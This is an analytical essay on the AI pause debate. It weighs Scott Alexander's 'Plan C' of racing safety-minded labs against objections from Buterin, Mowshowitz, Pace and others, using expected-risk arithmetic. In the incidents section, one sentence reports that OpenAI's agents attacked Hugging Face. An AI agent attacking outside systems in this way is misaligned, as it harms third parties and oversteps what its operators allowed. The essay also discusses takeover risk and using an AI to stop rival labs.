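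Alexander would rather have everyone stop. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March 2026, is an imaginary conversation in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that America and China could both verify, while an opponent keeps mistaking this for a proposal that America stop alone. The supporter doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either. In July, *Introducing Plan A* recommended a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes the best decisions they think the United States could make, and it centres on a joint system of regulation with China.

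In "Against SURA", Plan A means any attempt to get a global pause, and Plan C is what people should do without one. Under Plan C, the companies that worry about alignment build as long a lead as they can over those that don't. Shortly before AI becomes dangerous enough to take over, they stop advancing and use the lead to make one system safe, with AI doing much of the research. They then release it "at the last possible moment" before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes that phrase in his reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

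Alexander thinks Plan A is better but will probably fail, so much of the hope for a good outcome rests on Plan C. If the demand to stop unilaterally succeeded, it would remove the companies and employees that Plan C depends on and leave the race to people who had never worried. He also thinks it would do Plan A more harm than good. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working.

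Oliver Habryka, who helped to build the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a single side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Much of the dispute depends on this estimate. If a careful company would fail 90% of the time, a rival could be at most 10 percentage points more likely to fail, so keeping that rival out would reduce the risk by at most 10 points, even if the careful company were certain to be first. The gain from racing is much larger if Alexander's figure for Plan C is right and the rivals are as dangerous as he fears.

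### Objections to the plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *AI #197*, replied that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. Alexander had compared working on frontier AI with using it, because customers also speed up development a little. Mowshowitz, appalled, called the comparison another case of "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will" and wrote, "I fully reject it."

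Mowshowitz rejects outright the idea that an act is fine because someone else would otherwise do it, but he doesn't conclude that building is always the wrong choice. He allows that a person who has weighed the costs and benefits might decide to do something slightly evil, but says they shouldn't pretend it isn't evil. This is close to the moderate view of Captain Responsible, on which the captain may be right to lead the raid but still bears some blame for it.

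Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C in practice. Plan C would suffer if every worried company and employee obeyed, but a few resignations with public warnings raise the alarm without closing any company. He expects reasonable versions of the appeal to help both plans. He may be right about the numbers, but the few who resign are likely to be the most worried, and their caution is part of what made their employer safer. In the calculation, a company that loses them may move from 15% towards 30%.

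Mowshowitz is also less hopeful about Plan C. Alexander thinks AI models pick up some virtue by learning to imitate people, but Mowshowitz considers that idea badly misleading. He can imagine the plan succeeding if a series of partial fixes holds long enough for AI to take over the alignment research. But the fixes may not work, and he thinks the companies are probably too poorly run to carry them out. Even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted could lead to disaster, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with it. In *AI #197* he wrote that without such a plan it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence.

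Alexander's critics also questioned whether a company that stops alone is necessarily giving up. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops its frontier training runs on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and to its existing products, and resumes if nobody follows. Alexander concedes deep in his post that such versions exist. Irving thinks Alexander's objections don't apply to them, and adds that a company may find it easier to pause than to promise to pause if others do. To keep that promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

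A trial pause of this kind can add little risk even if nobody follows it. Suppose a careful company has a one in three chance of being first, and a failed trial reduces this to 30%. If the risk is 15% when the careful company is first and 30% when a rival is, the failed trial raises the total risk by half a percentage point. If a successful trial would lower the total risk by 10 points, it is worth attempting as long as the chance of success is above about 5%. Permanent withdrawal would need a much higher chance of success, so Alexander's case against surrender doesn't rule out a trial.

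Plan C includes a pause, when the leaders stop advancing to work on safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. The article applies the model to Amodei's proposals for slowing down, but Plan C has the same weakness, because its leaders would be using up their lead just when a rival had the most reason to speed up.

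The release date would also depend on the rival. If the careful companies have eight months before the rival releases its system and need ten to make their own safe, they have to choose between releasing a system they don't trust and letting a worse one come out first. They would then be using the worse-actor version of the argument again, with much more at stake and almost no time to think.

Releasing a safe system first also does not by itself stop a careless company from releasing an unsafe one a month later. The winners would have to get their government to shut the rival down, or use their own AI to do it. If they leave rivals free, they may add a danger without removing one. But reliably stopping rivals would give a few companies, probably all in one country, power over everybody else, and foreign governments have reason to fear that power even if the people who hold it mean well.

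### Ukraine, elections and a second militia

Buterin objects mainly to that power. In *Contra Scott on SURA* he compares Plan C with a much cruder post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds the same plan in both: AI is dangerous, we are the good side, so we should build it first. Alexander's version is thoughtful and reluctant and the other is jingoistic, but both lead to acceleration. Buterin argues that in most conflicts each side sincerely believes it is just. Anyone who accepts this should be wary of any rule that the just side must win at all costs.

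Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He wrote that people who rely on the second kind can at best hope "to win by coincidence". Buterin thinks Plan C relies on the second kind. Chips and engineers work just as well for a reckless company as for a careful one, so a race rewards speed, not caution.

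Alexander answered that a mutual pause is still his first choice, and a pause among the safety-minded companies his second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but saw no reason to press the better side to surrender if they did. Ben Pace (2026) quotes four comparisons from this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate the debate there.

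He admits that none of these comparisons is perfect, and the entry calculation shows where they go wrong. Voting for the Democrats doesn't make anyone less safe if the Republicans win, so d is close to zero. Ukraine's soldiers may fail to save their country, but their own side's victory isn't the disaster they are fighting to prevent, whereas a careful AI company's victory still has a 15% chance of killing everyone. The nuclear comparison fails because, as Hunter Ash said, building superintelligence amounts to using it. Twitter fits a little better, because each good writer who stays makes the site more attractive and so adds to the harm.

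Pace offers comparisons in which the better side creates the same danger as the side it wants to stop. In the first, you govern Mexico, and drug cartels are arming to overthrow you. A group of citizens is also arming. They plan to overthrow you first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In the second, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would ruin the world's harvests and cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building that many so it can threaten everyone with extinction and seize power. Thirdistan is racing to do the same first, so that it can then disarm Badistan. Pace asks whether, after stopping the cartels or Badistan, you would reward the rival group or stop it too.

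Most readers will want to stop both, but doing so removes the worse actor, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the worse actor. Under Plan A, he hopes for a government that can stop both sides, so he could agree with Pace about Mexico and Thirdistan and still keep his view of Plan C.

The other two comparisons are harder for Alexander to answer. In one, TwitBook is a social network so addictive that its users are dying, and it may eventually kill everyone. Some people build a rival, FaceSpace, that is just as deadly, and plan to fix it once the whole world has joined. Even though nobody has stopped TwitBook, joining FaceSpace still looks like madness. In Pace's last case, your employer works on AI safety while another company builds a doomsday device. Your employer then starts building one too, arguing that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

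The word "slightly" matters a great deal there, because a gap of one point and a one in three chance of winning would justify adding only a third of a point to the risk. FaceSpace, too, is no safer than TwitBook until its owners have won and kept their promise. A defender of Anthropic would say that the company is much safer than its rivals while the race is still on, and that both stories leave this out. Whether the analogies hold therefore depends on a factual question about how much safer the careful company is.

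### If every company thinks it is the safest

Suppose that three companies each put their own risk of causing a catastrophe at 15% and everyone else's at 30%. Company A is already building. B expects an even chance of being first if it joins, so it thinks joining would reduce the overall risk as long as its entry adds less than 7.5 points. It would add 2, so it enters. C expects a one in three chance, which makes its limit 5 points. It would also add 2, so it enters too. B believes it has cut the risk by 5.5 points, and C believes it has cut it by another 3.

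Now suppose that all three are equally careful and that the true risk is 25% whoever wins. By acting on the worse-actor version of the argument, B and C have raised the risk from 25% to 29%, even though each applied it correctly to its own estimates.

If three companies each think they are the safest, at least two are wrong, and each should ask why it expects to be the one that is right. Suppose their true risks are 15%, 25% and 35%, and a company has no idea which of these is its own. Its expected risk is then 25%, the same as each rival's, so it should stay out of the race if entering would add any risk at all.

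Even a company that thinks it is probably safer than its rivals may increase the overall risk by entering the race. Suppose it is either 15 points safer than they are or 15 points more dangerous. It has a one in three chance of being first, and entering would add 2 points to the risk. If p is the probability that it is the safer one, the expected benefit of entering is 5(2p − 1) points, which is greater than 2 only if p is above 70%. A company that is 60% sure it is safer should therefore stay out, even though 60% is already a confident estimate when every company believes the same about itself.

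This doesn't show that the worse-actor version is false, since both sides in a lawsuit usually believe they are right, and one of them often is. The rule "race only if you really are much safer" would do little harm if companies could reliably tell whether they were. In practice they have to act on their own beliefs, so the rule becomes "race if you believe that you are much safer", and every confident company races. Unlike in a lawsuit, where a judge decides between the two sides, each AI company judges its own case while everyone else bears the risk.

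### What could justify the belief?

A company's sincere fear of AI doesn't distinguish it from other AI companies, whose leaders have also warned of catastrophe. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for frontier AI development to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Short voluntary delays don't distinguish the companies either, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced one.

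Better evidence would come from outside evaluators who had access to several companies and applied the same tests to each. They could compare how often models misbehave, how quickly staff notice, and whether managers delay a release when the results are bad. Amodei has promised evaluators this kind of access at Anthropic, and *AI #197* says OpenAI will allow at least some. A company could also publish forecasts of how its next model will fail and let others check them. People who had worked at two rivals could say which was more careful, as long as they no longer owned shares in either.

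Incidents are also evidence of how careful a developer is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while Amodei reported only milder incidents at Anthropic. This counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, but the difference could reflect luck, or differences in what the companies looked for and chose to disclose.

The worse-actor version of the argument depends on how much safer the careful developer is, which even a good safety ranking doesn't show. A company can come first in every comparison and be only slightly safer than its rivals. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the most careful company and the least careful may fail for the same reason.

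A company's present conduct also does not show what it will do when its lead is short and its investors are impatient. Anthropic has already dropped its 2023 promise to pause, citing its competitors. It may have had good reasons, but a company that relaxes its rules because rivals are close gives some evidence of how it will behave when they are closer. The most convincing evidence would therefore be a constraint that the company can't remove by itself, such as a licence that a regulator can withdraw or an outside body that can block a release.

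### Alexander's best answer

Alexander has a better reply to the symmetry objection than his analogies suggest. The objection rests on imagining that everyone follows the same rule, but only people who already worry about the danger listen to a public appeal to stop. If they all leave, the remaining companies are run by people who think the danger is imaginary and who are unlikely to use up a hard-won lead preventing it. Alexander made the same point about Twitter, that an appeal to conscience removes the conscientious people.

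This answer assumes only that companies which worry about losing control of AI are safer than companies which don't. No company has to think itself the best of all. A company that dismisses the danger doesn't claim to handle it better than others, because it says there is nothing to handle. Outsiders can often tell the two kinds of company apart by what their leaders say and what they spend on safety, so the claim doesn't rest only on the worried companies' judgment of themselves.

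This argument is a persuasive reason not to drive every worried person out of AI, but it supports much less of the actual race. The leaders of nearly all the top American AI companies say they are worried, so when one company overtakes another, it usually displaces one whose leaders say they have the same fears. These companies may differ little in how careful they are, so the risk that any of them can justify adding to get ahead of the others may also be small.

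Racing one another also uses up the worried companies' lead over careless ones, which Plan C depends on. If the worried companies are together eight months ahead of the nearest careless one, they have up to eight months for safety work, as long as they all stop at the same time. If each fears being overtaken by the others, none can stop for longer than its lead over the next worried company, which might be a few weeks. They then use most of their lead over the careless company to compete with each other.

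So Alexander's best answer leads to his second choice, a pause among the companies that take the danger seriously. They may need an exemption from competition law, which Amodei has asked for, before they can agree on limits. Until they have tried to agree on a pause, a worried company can't use "Against SURA" to justify speeding up to stay ahead of another, because Alexander offered Plan C only if bargaining has failed.
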